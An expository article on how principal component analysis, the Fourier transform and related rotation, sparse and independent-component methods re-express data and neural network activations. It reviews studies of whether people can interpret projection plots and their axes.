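# Interpretability of low-dimensional projections of data and model representations

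## What do principal component analysis and the Fourier transform do to data?

Principal component analysis (PCA) and the Fourier transform both describe data in new coordinates. PCA finds the directions in which the rows of a table of measurements differ most. The Fourier transform writes a signal, such as a sound recording, as a sum of waves. Both methods are old, and Karl Pearson published the idea behind PCA in 1901. MRI scanners and mobile phones now use the Fourier transform. Researchers who study neural networks use both methods because the numbers inside a network are hard to interpret directly and might be easier to interpret in other coordinates.

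*Principal component analysis*, a review of the method by Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), describes PCA as "increasing interpretability but at the same time minimizing information loss". The claim about information loss is a theorem if "information" means variance. No theorem guarantees the gain in interpretability, which depends on who is looking and on whether they want to understand the data or a model that uses the data.

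### Tables, points and weighted sums

A data table has a row for each object and a column for each variable. With two columns, such as people's arm and leg lengths, each row can be plotted as a point on graph paper. With nine columns, each row is a point in a nine-dimensional space. Nobody can draw that space, but distances and angles in it follow the same formulas as on paper, so the rows still form a cloud with a shape, long in some directions and thin in others.

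A linear projection replaces the columns with fewer new ones, each a weighted sum of the old:

$$t = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_px_p$$

Averaging five exam marks is a projection that turns them into one number by giving each mark a weight of one fifth and adding the results. Two sets of weights give two new numbers for each row of data, which is enough for a scatter plot. If the squares of the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum is also the position where a perpendicular from the data point meets a line through the origin. A set of such lines that serves as axes for the whole space is called a basis.

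A neural network's internal values can be put in the same kind of table. A network passes its input through layers, and each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into another list, called the layer's activation for that input. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) write the activation as a vector of $d$ numbers, which is a point in $d$-dimensional space. Running 10,000 sentences through a layer of 512 units and saving the activation at the last word of each gives a table of 10,000 rows and 512 columns. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to the internal states of a small network and traced their path as the network processed the successive words of a sentence. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count his study among the forerunners of today's work on network internals.

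But while each column in the table of body measurements has a name, a column of activations has only a number, such as unit 37, and often no single meaning that could serve as its name. Barez and colleagues describe polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds strongly to several concepts with no connection that a person can see. So a weighted sum in the neuron basis, where each unit has its own axis, mostly combines quantities people don't understand, unlike a weighted sum of body measurements.

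### PCA on two variables

Take the arm and leg lengths of 101 people, and suppose that the two have a correlation of 0.8.

PCA first centres the table by subtracting each column's mean, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin. In this example the analyst also standardises the data by dividing each column by its standard deviation. Each column then has a variance of 1, and a value of 1.5 means one and a half standard deviations above the column's mean.

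Next comes the covariance matrix, a small square table with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. For standardised columns the covariance is just the correlation:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The method now looks for the weighted sum with the largest variance. Call the standardised lengths $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the weights $a_1$ and $a_2$. Larger weights would inflate the variance without limit, so PCA requires $a_1^2 + a_2^2 = 1$. The variance of $a_1z_1 + a_2z_2$ is then

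$$a_1^2 + a_2^2 + 2(0.8)\,a_1a_2 = 1 + 1.6\,a_1a_2,$$

and the product $a_1a_2$ is largest when the two weights are equal, at $1/\sqrt{2}$ or about 0.71 each. The variance there is 1.8.

With more columns nobody can spot the answer this way, and linear algebra takes over. Jolliffe and Cadima show that the best weights must satisfy

$$Ca = \lambda a.$$

A vector $a$ with this property is an eigenvector of $C$. Multiplying it by $C$ changes its length but not the line it lies on. The number $\lambda$, its eigenvalue, is the variance along that line. In the example, multiplying $C$ by $(1, 1)$ gives $(1.8, 1.8)$, and multiplying it by $(1, -1)$ gives $(0.2, -0.2)$. The eigenvalues are therefore 1.8 and 0.2, and the two directions are perpendicular.

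The direction with the larger eigenvalue is the first principal component, PC1, and the other is PC2. The weights that define a component are its loadings. What a particular row gets when those weights are applied to it is its score. Someone with standardised arm length 1.5 and leg length 0.5 has a PC1 score of $(1.5 + 0.5)/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ and a PC2 score of $(1.5 - 0.5)/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. It is easy to put these into words. PC1 is long limbs against short ones, and PC2 is arms that are long for the legs. (Usage varies. Jolliffe and Cadima keep "principal component" for the column of scores and find it confusing that other authors give the name to the direction.)

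The two original variances add up to 2, and so do the two eigenvalues. PC1 accounts for $1.8/2$, or 90%, of this total, and this share is called its explained variance. An analyst who keeps only PC1 can still rebuild each person's data approximately. The person above is rebuilt as $(1, 1)$ instead of $(1.5, 0.5)$. The error, $(0.5, -0.5)$, has length 0.71, which equals the discarded PC2 score. By Pythagoras, a point's squared distance from the origin is its squared PC1 score plus its squared distance from the PC1 line, here $2.5 = 2 + 0.5$. The distance from the origin is the same whichever line is chosen, so the line along which the points spread most is also the line that passes closest to them. In this sense, PCA minimises the loss of information. The same holds for planes and for flat subspaces of any dimension.

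For two standardised variables with any positive correlation $r$, PC1 always has equal loadings, and the eigenvalues are $1 + r$ and $1 - r$. At $r = 0.1$, PC1 is still "overall limb length", but it holds only 55% of the variance. At $r = 0$, every direction has the same variance, so PCA does not determine a unique first component. A component can have a clear name and account for very little of the variance, so loadings and explained variance need to be read together.

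Jolliffe and Cadima apply PCA to nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal, *Kuehneotherium*. PC1 holds 78.8% of the variance and PC2 16.7%, so a two-dimensional plot of the scores keeps over 95%. All nine loadings on PC1 have the same sign, and they interpret this component as overall size. On PC2, the three length measurements have negative loadings and the six height and width measurements have positive ones, so they interpret it as an aspect of shape. The large teeth lie on the left of the plot, but the side is arbitrary because an eigenvector multiplied by $-1$ is still an eigenvector, and different software may flip the plot.

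The choice of units can change the components substantially. *Principal component analysis*, a course page from the Swiss university EPFL, demonstrates this with three columns of random numbers, one of them multiplied by 1,000 as if converted from metres to millimetres. Without standardising, PC1 is almost entirely that column and holds practically all the variance. After standardising, the three components hold 38%, 34% and 28%. Standardising is also a choice, because it gives equal weight to a standard deviation of each variable. It changed little for the teeth, which were all measured in the same units and had similar variances, and the first two components held 93.7% of the variance.

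The analyst also chooses how many components to keep. Jolliffe and Cadima call 70% of the variance a common cut-off, "if subjective". The EPFL page suggests looking for an elbow, the point where a graph of each component's share of the variance flattens out, and adds that this is a judgement rather than a rule. Often analysts keep two components simply because two can be plotted on a flat page.

### The same result from the singular value decomposition

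PCA does not need the covariance matrix at all. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any table $X$ into three factors,

$$X = UDV^\top,$$

where the columns of $U$ and of $V$ are perpendicular and have length 1, and $D$ has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The diagonal entries, the singular values, run from largest to smallest. The symbol $\top$ means that rows and columns change places.

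Suppose $X$ is the centred table, with $n$ rows. Its covariance matrix is $X^\top X/(n-1)$. Put the three factors in place of $X$, and the two copies of $U$ cancel:

$$C = \frac{X^\top X}{n-1} = V\,\frac{D^2}{n-1}\,V^\top$$

This is the eigenvector equation for all components at once. The columns of $V$ are the loadings, each squared singular value divided by $n - 1$ is an eigenvalue, and the scores are $XV = UD$. For the 101 people, the squared singular values are 180 and 20, and dividing them by 100 gives the eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2 again.

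In practice, people compute PCA with the SVD. According to the EPFL page, this is more accurate, and it avoids building a covariance matrix, which would have 100 million entries for a table with 10,000 columns. Papers on neural networks often mention only an SVD of the activations, which is PCA if the activations were centred first.

### The discrete Fourier transform

A signal is a row of numbers whose order matters, such as temperatures through a day. The discrete Fourier transform takes $N$ such numbers, $x_0$ to $x_{N-1}$, and returns $N$ coefficients:

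$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i kn/N}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, N-1$$

The exponential is shorthand for a pair of waves, since $e^{-i\theta} = \cos\theta - i\sin\theta$, where $i$ is the square root of $-1$. So each coefficient is again a weighted sum of the original numbers. The weights trace a cosine and a sine that complete $k$ cycles over the length of the signal. Smith (2003), in *The Discrete Fourier Transform (DFT)*, defines the coefficient as the inner product of the signal with such a wave, the same multiply-and-add that produces a PCA score. A second formula recovers the signal exactly:

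$$x_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} X_k\, e^{2\pi i kn/N}$$

Take four temperatures, at noon, six in the evening, midnight and six in the morning: 3, 1, −1 and 1 degrees. For $k = 0$ all the weights are 1, and $X_0 = 4$, four times the average. For $k = 1$ the weights are $1, -i, -1, i$, and

$$X_1 = 3 - i + 1 + i = 4.$$

For $k = 2$ the weights alternate between 1 and −1, and $X_2 = 3 - 1 - 1 - 1 = 0$. The last coefficient, $X_3$, is 4. It adds nothing new, because for a signal of ordinary real numbers the upper coefficients mirror the lower ones. Fed into the second formula, the four coefficients give

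$$x_n = 1 + 2\cos(\pi n/2),$$

an average of one degree with a daily swing of two degrees either way. Four readings have become a short description that makes sense to anyone who has lived through a day.

If everything happens six hours later, the readings are 1, 3, 1, −1 and the coefficients become $4, -4i, 0, 4i$. Their sizes are the same as before, and only their phases, meaning their directions as complex numbers, have changed. The size of a coefficient gives the strength of a wave, and the phase gives its timing. Plots of a spectrum often show only the sizes, so a reader could not use them to tell these two days apart.

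Computing the Fourier transform directly from its formula takes about $N^2$ multiplications. The fast Fourier transform, in use since 1965, needs about $N\log N$ operations. In November 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the minimum in the standard theoretical model is about $N\sqrt{\log N}$. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that this changes very little in practice. The output is the same whichever method is used.

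### Axes from the data and axes fixed in advance

PCA computes its weights from the data table, while the Fourier transform takes its weights from a formula. Measuring fifty more people would change the covariance matrix and, with nine variables, the loadings too, which is why Jolliffe and Cadima call PCA adaptive. The Fourier weights for four samples are the same whether the numbers are temperatures or share prices. *Changing Coordinates* (Smith, 2007) describes the transform as a move to coordinates along sampled waves.

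Each Fourier axis represents a fixed number of cycles per record, $k$, whatever the data. Two laboratories that sample in the same way can therefore compare their coefficients for $k = 5$ directly. Before comparing their PC2s, they need to check the loadings, because the two components may be different mixtures of variables or the same mixture with the sign reversed. A PCA axis also has no name until someone reads the loadings and proposes one, and whether people do this well has to be tested experimentally.

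However, a fixed basis may suit the data badly. If the four readings are 4, 0, 0, 0, with a single spike at noon, the Fourier coefficients are 4, 4, 4, 4, so describing the spike takes four non-zero numbers instead of one. Each coefficient still has an exact meaning as a wave, but together they describe the spike less directly than the original readings do.

Both methods keep the number of dimensions the same. PCA turns two columns of data into two columns of scores without losing information, which the EPFL page calls a "lossless change of basis" and compares to rotating the axes. The Fourier transform turns $N$ numbers into $N$ coefficients. The number of dimensions falls only when someone drops some of the new coordinates, and only that step makes the result a projection in the strict sense. PCA provides an order for dropping them, starting with the smallest variance. Fourier coefficients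 are ordered by frequency, which may not match their order of importance. In the first temperature record, $X_2$ is zero and can be dropped without losing anything, but dropping $X_1$ and its mirror image $X_3$ leaves only a constant one degree.

Variance is also not always the right measure of importance. Jolliffe and Cadima mention that the last few components can be the interesting ones for finding outliers. In the example above, a person with very long arms and short legs would hardly stand out on PC1 but would be far from everyone else on PC2.

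### Other ways to find directions, and ways to test them

Independent component analysis (ICA) also learns its directions from the data. PCA scores are uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other. For example, if $x$ is distributed symmetrically around zero, $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated even though $x$ determines $x^2$. ICA chooses directions that make the scores as close to statistically independent as possible, and these directions need not be perpendicular in the original space. Its textbook use is to separate several voices recorded by several microphones.

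A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it as an encoder, which turns an activation into a longer list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises having many non-zero entries, so each activation is rebuilt as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *Position* (2025) notes that if both parts are linear and nothing enforces sparsity, PCA gives the smallest rebuilding error. A sparse autoencoder differs from PCA because it enforces sparsity and learns more directions than the activation has dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of these networks and finds that differences in design and evaluation make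 it hard to conclude how well they work.

A linear probe, by contrast, starts with a label that a person has chosen. It is a simple classifier trained to predict the label from a weighted sum of the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the label in linear form. The result depends heavily on the choice of label. Lee and colleagues describe how Neel Nanda and others probed a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99% on the same network.

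A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use ablation, which means removing something from the activations, running the rest of the computation, and measuring how much the output changes. Barez and colleagues describe two common replacements for what is removed, zero and the average activation. When activations are centred, setting a principal component's score to zero replaces the value along that direction with the average and leaves the other directions unchanged. If the person with lengths $(1.5, 0.5)$ were an activation, ablating PC1 would leave $(0.5, -0.5)$ as the input to the rest of the network.

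### The picture, the axes and the model

Demiralp, who built an interactive tool for exploring projected data, writes in *Clustrophile* (2017) that "What do the axes mean?" is probably the question users ask most often about projection plots. But people who call a projection interpretable may have answered a different question.

The plot of the fossil teeth is visually interpretable because a viewer can see a compact group of points and a looser one without knowing what either axis measures. Jolliffe and Cadima report that the compact group is thought to be one species of *Kuehneotherium* and the looser one a related, unidentified animal.

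Semantic interpretability means understanding what the axes of a projection measure. For the teeth, a person can name the axes size and shape because the nine original columns had names. A plot of activations may show groups that are just as distinct, even though PC1 is a weighted sum of 512 units that nobody can describe. Every Fourier axis has an exact name, but a scatter plot of two coefficients can still have no visible structure.

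A model can be hard to understand even when its inputs are few and named. For example, a network that sorts the teeth into species from their two scores may still compute its answer using thousands of weights that nobody understands. If the scores instead summarise the network's own activations, the plot shows where those activations lie, but not whether the network uses the two directions. An ablation might show whether it does.

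## Can people understand the axes of a projection?

Anyone who runs PCA can read off the weights that define its axes. For this reason, Bardos, Mollas and colleagues (2022), in *Local Explanation of Dimensionality Reduction*, call PCA and other linear methods "intrinsically interpretable". But Uriot, Alderliesten and colleagues (2022), in *On genetic programming representations and fitness functions for interpretable dimensionality reduction*, call PCA "unintelligible" when there are many variables, because every variable enters every component. *Visualizing dimensionality reduction of systems biology data* (2012) similarly argues that it is hard to give a biological, physical or chemical meaning to a mixture of all the original measurements.

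Part of the disagreement comes from how many columns the data has. Bardos and colleagues use the Iris dataset, which has four measurements per flower. From the PC1 weights of 0.36, −0.08, 0.86 and 0.36, they conclude that the third measurement influences PC1 most. This reading is fair for PC1 but works badly for PC3, where the weights are −0.58, 0.60, 0.08 and 0.55. They pick the second measurement because its weight is the largest, although two others are almost as large. Uriot and colleagues work with tables of up to 90 columns, where this kind of reading is even harder. They prefer genetic programming, which evolves short formulas through mutation and selection. On a table of 19 image features, it produced the axis $x_{18} - x_6 - x_8$. This formula is shorter than a PCA axis, but neither group bases its argument on a test with readers.

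### Rating plots and remembering formulas

Icke and Rosenberg (2012), in *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, ran two studies with the same 20 people. One tested visual interpretability using scatter plots, and the other tested semantic interpretability using formulas. All the participants had or were pursuing graduate degrees, in fields from physics to accounting.

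For the visual half of their study, Icke and Rosenberg used four datasets: tumours in 2 classes, wines in 3, image segments in 7 and olive oils in 9. They chose ten scatter plots from each, covering good and bad views. Colours marked the classes, but the plots didn't name the data or the axes. Participants rated each plot from 0 (very good) to 1 (very bad), with no instructions on what "good" meant.

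Icke and Rosenberg then compared the median ratings with ten automated measures of class separation. The best single measure was the performance of a support vector machine, a classifier that here draws straight boundaries between classes. A straight-line fit using this measure accounted for 55% of the variation in the ratings ($R^2 = 0.55$). Two of the ten measures were not significantly related to the ratings. The best measure also changed with the dataset. The Dunn index, which compares the gaps between groups with the groups' widths, had an $R^2$ of 0.81 on the wines but only 0.13 on the olive oils.

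A weighted combination of six measures reached 0.86 over all 40 plots, but Icke and Rosenberg fitted seven numbers to those same plots, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. They used leave-one-out cross-validation but did not test the formula on a fifth dataset. Within single datasets, the combination reached 0.91 on the image segments but only 0.63 on the wines and 0.57 on the olive oils, where some single measures did better. The plots showed pairs of original attributes, such as two chemical properties of a wine, so the ratings are evidence about how people judge class separation, and only indirectly about PCA plots.

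In the semantic half, each participant saw a formula for 10 seconds and then wrote it down from memory with a tablet pen. They also rated how hard it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult). There were 25 formulas, built from the letters t, u, x, y and z. These are six of them:

| Formula | Correct copies, out of 20 | Median difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| $\log(x)$ | 20 | 0.00 |
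| $0.2t + uy$ | 20 | 0.25 |
| $e^{\sqrt{\log(t^2)}}$ | 19 | 0.25 |
| $\log(x) + \log(y) - \log(t) - \log(x)$ | 12 | 0.38 |
| $((tx)/u) - ((y-z)/x)$ | 2 | 0.63 |
| $0.1t + 0.5u + 0.2z + 0.4y + 0.3x$ | 1 | 0.75 |

The last formula has the form of a PCA axis for five variables, and one person in 20 could reproduce it. Participants generally gave higher difficulty ratings to formulas that fewer people reproduced correctly (a correlation of 0.94). The number of operators alone accounted for 80% of the variation in the ratings. Repetition within a formula helped people remember it. The sum of logarithms and the difference of fractions in the table are equally long, but six times as many people remembered the sum of logarithms.

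### Remembering a formula and understanding it

Copying the five-variable sum requires remembering five numbers and five letters in an arbitrary order, which readers of a loading table don't have to do because the table stays on the screen. The nested formula $e^{\sqrt{\log(t^2)}}$ is easy to copy because it has few parts, but that doesn't mean that 19 people knew how its value changes when $t$ doubles.

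Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, asked about use instead. In an online survey, 334 people answered multiple-choice questions about automatically generated formulas. Some questions gave values for the variables and asked for the approximate output. Others asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it stays bounded. Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence and fitted a score out of 100:

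$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_{nao} - 4.5\,n_{naoc}$$

Here $\ell$ is the formula's size, $n_o$ the number of operations, $n_{nao}$ the number of operations other than the four arithmetic ones, and $n_{naoc}$ how many of these are nested directly inside one another. The five-variable sum has size 19 and nine operations, all arithmetic, so it scores about 71. The nested exponential scores about 49, which reverses their order in the memory test. The comparison is rough because the fitted score has an average error of 26% and the survey's formulas had at most four variables. Still, it suggests that a weighted sum is much easier to work with than to memorise.

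Icke and Rosenberg used bare letters for the variables to keep subject knowledge out of the results. This is a serious limitation for axes, because people use that knowledge to name them. For example, people can name the "size" axis of the fossil teeth without the exact weights if they know that the weights share a sign and that the variables are tooth measurements. The axis is a sum of nine terms, so by the memory test it should be impossible to understand.

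Scientists also interpret directions other than the axes. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a survey of published papers, describes biologists who use a plot of loadings to interpret four components, and chemists who interpret diagonal directions on a plot as changes in an enzyme's state. It concludes that the guidelines for such interpretations are unclear. If a diagonal can have a meaning, the axes may not be more meaningful than other directions.

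### Other axes for the same plane

Suppose an analyst keeps $k$ components. Put their scores in a table $T$ and their loadings in a table $P$, so that the data are approximately $TP^\top$. Now take any rotation of the $k$ axes, written as a square matrix $R$ with $RR^\top = I$, where $I$ is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Rotate the scores and the loadings together:

$$(TR)(PR)^\top = T\,RR^\top P^\top = TP^\top$$

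Rotating the axes within the plane (or higher-dimensional subspace) they span leaves every reconstructed value and the total retained variance unchanged. Park, Ceulemans and Van Deun (2023), in *A critical assessment of sparse PCA (research)*, point out that any invertible matrix $A$ can transform the scores, not just a rotation, if the loadings are transformed by its inverse. PCA removes this freedom by choosing and ordering its axes by variance, a convention unrelated to what the axes mean.

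The limb measurements from the 101 people show how much the names of the axes can change. Rotating PC1 (overall limb length) and PC2 (arms that are long for the legs) by 45 degrees turns them back into arm length and leg length. For the person with scores of 1.41 and 0.71, this recovers the original values of 1.5 and 0.5. Both pairs of axes describe the two limb measurements completely and have clear names.

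Rotation does have a cost. PCA scores are uncorrelated, and rotated scores usually are not. If two components have variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and the axes turn by an angle $\theta$, the covariance of the new scores has size

$$(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\,\sin\theta\cos\theta.$$

For the limbs this is $(1.8 - 0.2) \times 0.5 = 0.8$, the correlation between arm and leg length that PCA had removed.

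### Components with nearly equal eigenvalues

If $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$, that covariance is zero at every angle, and PCA's convention no longer selects anything. Call the two eigenvectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ and their shared eigenvalue $\lambda$. Then any mixture of them is an eigenvector too:

$$C(\cos\theta\,v_1 + \sin\theta\,v_2) = \lambda(\cos\theta\,v_1 + \sin\theta\,v_2)$$

In a real sample the two eigenvalues are never exactly equal, so software always returns two definite directions. Szwagier and Pennec (2023), in *The curse of isotropy*, drew 25 samples from a round two-dimensional cloud and ran PCA on each, and the components pointed in all directions. More data would not have helped, because the underlying cloud has no longest direction.

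Szwagier and Pennec also propose a rule for spotting the problem. They compare two Gaussian models of the data, one with distinct eigenvalues and one in which two neighbouring eigenvalues are equal, using a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. With $n$ rows, the simpler model wins if the gap between the two, as a share of the larger, is below $\delta$:

$$\frac{\delta}{2} = 1 - n^{2/n} + n^{1/n}\sqrt{n^{2/n} - 1}$$

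For 1,000 rows, the rule gives a threshold of 21%, so eigenvalues of 1 and 0.8 are too close to interpret separately unless the table has at least about 1,000 rows. Other selection criteria gave thresholds of 10–20%, so the exact figure depends on the criterion chosen. All but one of the classical datasets checked had at least one pair of eigenvalues with a gap below the threshold, sometimes among the leading components that people usually interpret.

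The fossil teeth pass this test. With 88 teeth the threshold rises to about 47%, but the gaps are 79% between PC1 and PC2 and at least 73% between PC2 and PC3. The standardised random columns from the EPFL course page would fail even with 1,000 rows, as random numbers should, because the gaps between their components are only about 11% and 18%.

When individual principal components are hard to interpret, Szwagier and Pennec recommend interpreting the whole subspace that several of them span. In their analysis of 500 small patches from photographs of flowers, the leading components didn't resemble anything recognizable. They then grouped the first two components together, and the next three, and sampled many directions from the subspace each group spans. These directions included smooth light-and-dark patterns at varying orientations, and the components PCA had returned were an arbitrary few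 of them.

### Varimax

If every rotation fits equally well, an analyst can choose the one that is easiest to read. Henry Kaiser's varimax, published in 1958, is the most popular way to do so. Writing $l_{ij}$ for the loading of variable $i$ on axis $j$, with $p$ variables, it looks for the rotation that maximises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} l_{ij}^4 - \left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} l_{ij}^2\right)^2\right].$$

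The bracketed term is the variance of the squared loadings on one axis. It is high when a few loadings are large and the rest are close to zero, so a reader can name the axis from those few variables.

Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, reprint a small example from a questionnaire for engineering students. It comes from factor analysis, a relative of PCA in which a loading here is the correlation between a question and an axis. Three questions ask how well prepared the students feel to solve problems, and three ask how interesting they find engineering. Turning the axes by about 37 degrees, which is very close to the varimax solution, replaces each pair of loadings $(l_1, l_2)$ with $(0.8\,l_1 - 0.6\,l_2,\; 0.6\,l_1 + 0.8\,l_2)$:

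| Question | Axis 1 before | Axis 2 before | Axis 1 after | Axis 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared to define the problem | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Prepared to think up solutions | 0.78 | −0.39 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Prepared to detail a solution | 0.80 | −0.42 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Finds engineering topics interesting | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Finds solving problems interesting | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
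| Finds engineering fascinating | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.90 |

These values match the published rotated table to within about 0.01, and the varimax criterion rises from 0.02 to 0.27. Rotation doesn't change the sum of squared loadings in each row, so the two axes together describe every question as well as before. Axis 1 originally explained 52% of the variance and axis 2 explained 26%, but now each explains 39%. A rotated solution therefore has no natural "first" axis, and an analyst who later drops one loses 39% of the variance, compared with 26% for dropping the original axis 2.

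After the rotation, most people would call the axes "preparation" and "interest". The questionnaire's designers wrote the questions to measure these two things, so the axes are easier to name than they would be in most data. The unrotated axes also make sense. The first is a generally positive attitude and the second is more interest than preparation, the same pattern as size and shape in the fossil teeth. Rotation replaces an overall level and a contrast with two separate groups of variables, and which of these is clearer depends on what the reader wants to know.

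An old objection to naming rotated axes is that all rotations fit equally well if the underlying factors are Gaussian, as Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956. The statistician Cosma Shalizi asked of such factors, "how on Earth can we interpret them?" Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, answer that the objection depends on the Gaussian assumption. By a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell, a cloud of independent variables looks the same from every angle only if the variables are Gaussian, so other clouds have visible directions. Rohe and Zeng plotted principal components of the words in 300,000 New York Times articles and found streaks running out from the centre at an angle to the axes. Varimax rotated the axes to align with the streaks.

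Varimax can provably recover the original factors if they are independent and have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Factors that are zero for more than five sixths of the rows always meet the condition on tails. This condition suits newspaper topics, since most articles have nothing to do with any given topic, but not body measurements, which are often close to Gaussian. Nearly Gaussian factors also need far more data. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) derives a sufficient sample size that, for large samples, grows at least fourfold when the excess in the tails halves. Even when varimax recovers a factor, someone still has to work out what to call it.

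### Sparse and non-negative components

Analysts usually read a rotated table by ignoring the small loadings, such as the 0.15s above. Park, Ceulemans and Van Deun repeat earlier criticism that this is an arbitrary way to select variables, since the ignored loadings still contribute to the scores. Sparse PCA sets them to exactly zero. In one version it solves the usual PCA problem with an added limit $m$ on the number of variables:

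$$\text{maximise } a^\top C a \quad \text{subject to } a^\top a = 1 \text{ and at most } m \text{ non-zero weights}$$

The limit makes the problem very hard to solve exactly for wide tables. Most software searches step by step and can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Park, Ceulemans and Van Deun recommend many random starting points, because starting from the ordinary PCA solution, as is common, favours solutions close to it. Sparse components also explain less variance than ordinary ones and need not be perpendicular.

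In sparse PCA, "loading" can mean two things. Ordinary PCA uses the same numbers to compute a score from the variables and to rebuild the variables from the score. Sparse PCA uses a different set of numbers for each task, so an analyst has to decide which set should contain the zeros. This choice matters in the limb data, for example, when one component may use only one variable.

- With sparse weights, the score is just arm length. The analyst can still use it to rebuild both variables, predicting leg length as 0.8 times arm length. This accounts for $1 + 0.8^2 = 1.64$ of the total variance of 2, or 82%.
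- With sparse loadings, the component may rebuild only arm length. This accounts for 1 of 2, or 50%.

Ordinary PC1 held 90%, so setting a single weight to zero lowers this by 8 percentage points in one formulation and 40 in the other. *A Guide for Sparse PCA*, which compares six methods, also reports that results depend heavily on the formulation. Sparse weights can also mislead readers, as in this example, where an axis may use only arm length in its formula but its scores still carry a good deal of information about the legs.

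*Orthogonal simple component analysis* (2011) also simplifies the weights, by making them whole numbers while keeping the axes perpendicular and at a small angle to the principal components. Someone could then read an axis as, say, twice one measurement minus another, though the fit is slightly worse.

Non-negative matrix factorisation changes the signs instead. It approximates a table $X$ by a product of two smaller tables:

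$$\text{minimise } \lVert X - WH \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } W \ge 0 \text{ and } H \ge 0$$

Each row of $H$ is a pattern over the variables, and $W$ gives the amount of each pattern in each row of data. Since $W$ and $H$ have no negative entries, patterns can be added but not subtracted. For a table of word counts, a pattern might be a set of words that tend to occur together, and each article is a sum of topics in different amounts. An axis like "arms that are long for the legs" cannot occur, because it requires subtraction. This is a loss for a biologist who wants such contrasts. The method also needs data without negative values, which rules out centred tables and many network activations. The rotation problem is smaller but remains, since any change of axes that keeps $W$ and $H$ non-negative fits equally well.

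Another approach is for the analyst to name the subspaces before computing them. The method in *Disentangling Interpretable Factors with Supervised Independent Subspace Principal Component Analysis* (Su, Knowles and Rabadan, 2024) looks for several subspaces at once, rewarding each for depending on a variable the analyst has chosen and penalising overlap between them. The paper applies it to images of breast tumours, with one subspace tied to the radius of the cell nuclei and another to their symmetry. The names are as clear as the chosen variables, but Su and colleagues acknowledge that a named subspace can still contain structure that nobody has named.

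### Independent components and the meaning of word vectors

Independent component analysis (ICA) also ends with a rotation. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which starts with PCA and divides each component's scores by their standard deviation. After this, every direction has a variance of 1, so variance cannot distinguish one axis from another, just as with equal eigenvalues. ICA then rotates the axes until the scores along each are as far from Gaussian as possible, because a mixture of independent quantities tends to look more Gaussian than the quantities themselves. Like varimax, ICA cannot determine the axes if the data are Gaussian. Its results also vary slightly from run to run, and its components have no order of importance.

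Much of the testing of rotated axes has used word vectors, which are lists of a few hundred numbers that a program learns for each word from the words that appear near it. The columns have no names, so researchers can't interpret an axis from its loadings. They look instead at the words that score highest on it. In a word intrusion test, a person sees four or five of these words and one intruder that scores highly on some other axis. If people can pick out the intruder, the top words probably have something in common.

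Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, gave this test to three people, using both ends of each of 512 axes and five words per question. The annotators found the intruder 31% of the time for the original axes and 42% for the ICA axes, compared with 20% for guessing. All three agreed on the correct intruder in 9% of questions for the original axes and 19% for the ICA axes. The highest achievable score is well below 100%, because an ICA axis usually has a meaning at only one end. For example, one end might have words for sounds, such as "rumble" and "howl", while the words at the other end have no clear meaning in common.

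Musil and Mareček had the language model GPT-3.5, rather than people, judge the PCA axes. It found the intruder in 27% of cases, compared with 28% for the original axes and 46% for ICA. The researchers suggest that PCA packs as much as it can into the first components and leaves noise in the rest. If so, an average over 512 components is a poor guide to the first two or three, which are the ones people usually try to name. Testing whether people can name these components would require showing them the loadings, with real variable names, and asking.

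Results from an automatic version of the test also support rotation. It divides the average distance between the intruder and the top words by the average distance among the top words, so a value near 1 means the intruder does not stand out. Yamagiwa and colleagues obtained 1.13 for PCA, 1.26 for varimax and 1.57 for ICA. Park, Bak and Oh found that varimax raised the ratio from 1.26 to 1.48, and a related rotation raised it to 1.60. One original axis had "householder", "asked" and "indicted" among its top words, while a rotated axis had "twitter", "facebook" and "youtube". Sparsity alone does not guarantee a coherent axis, since sparse vectors with ten times as many dimensions scored only 1.09.

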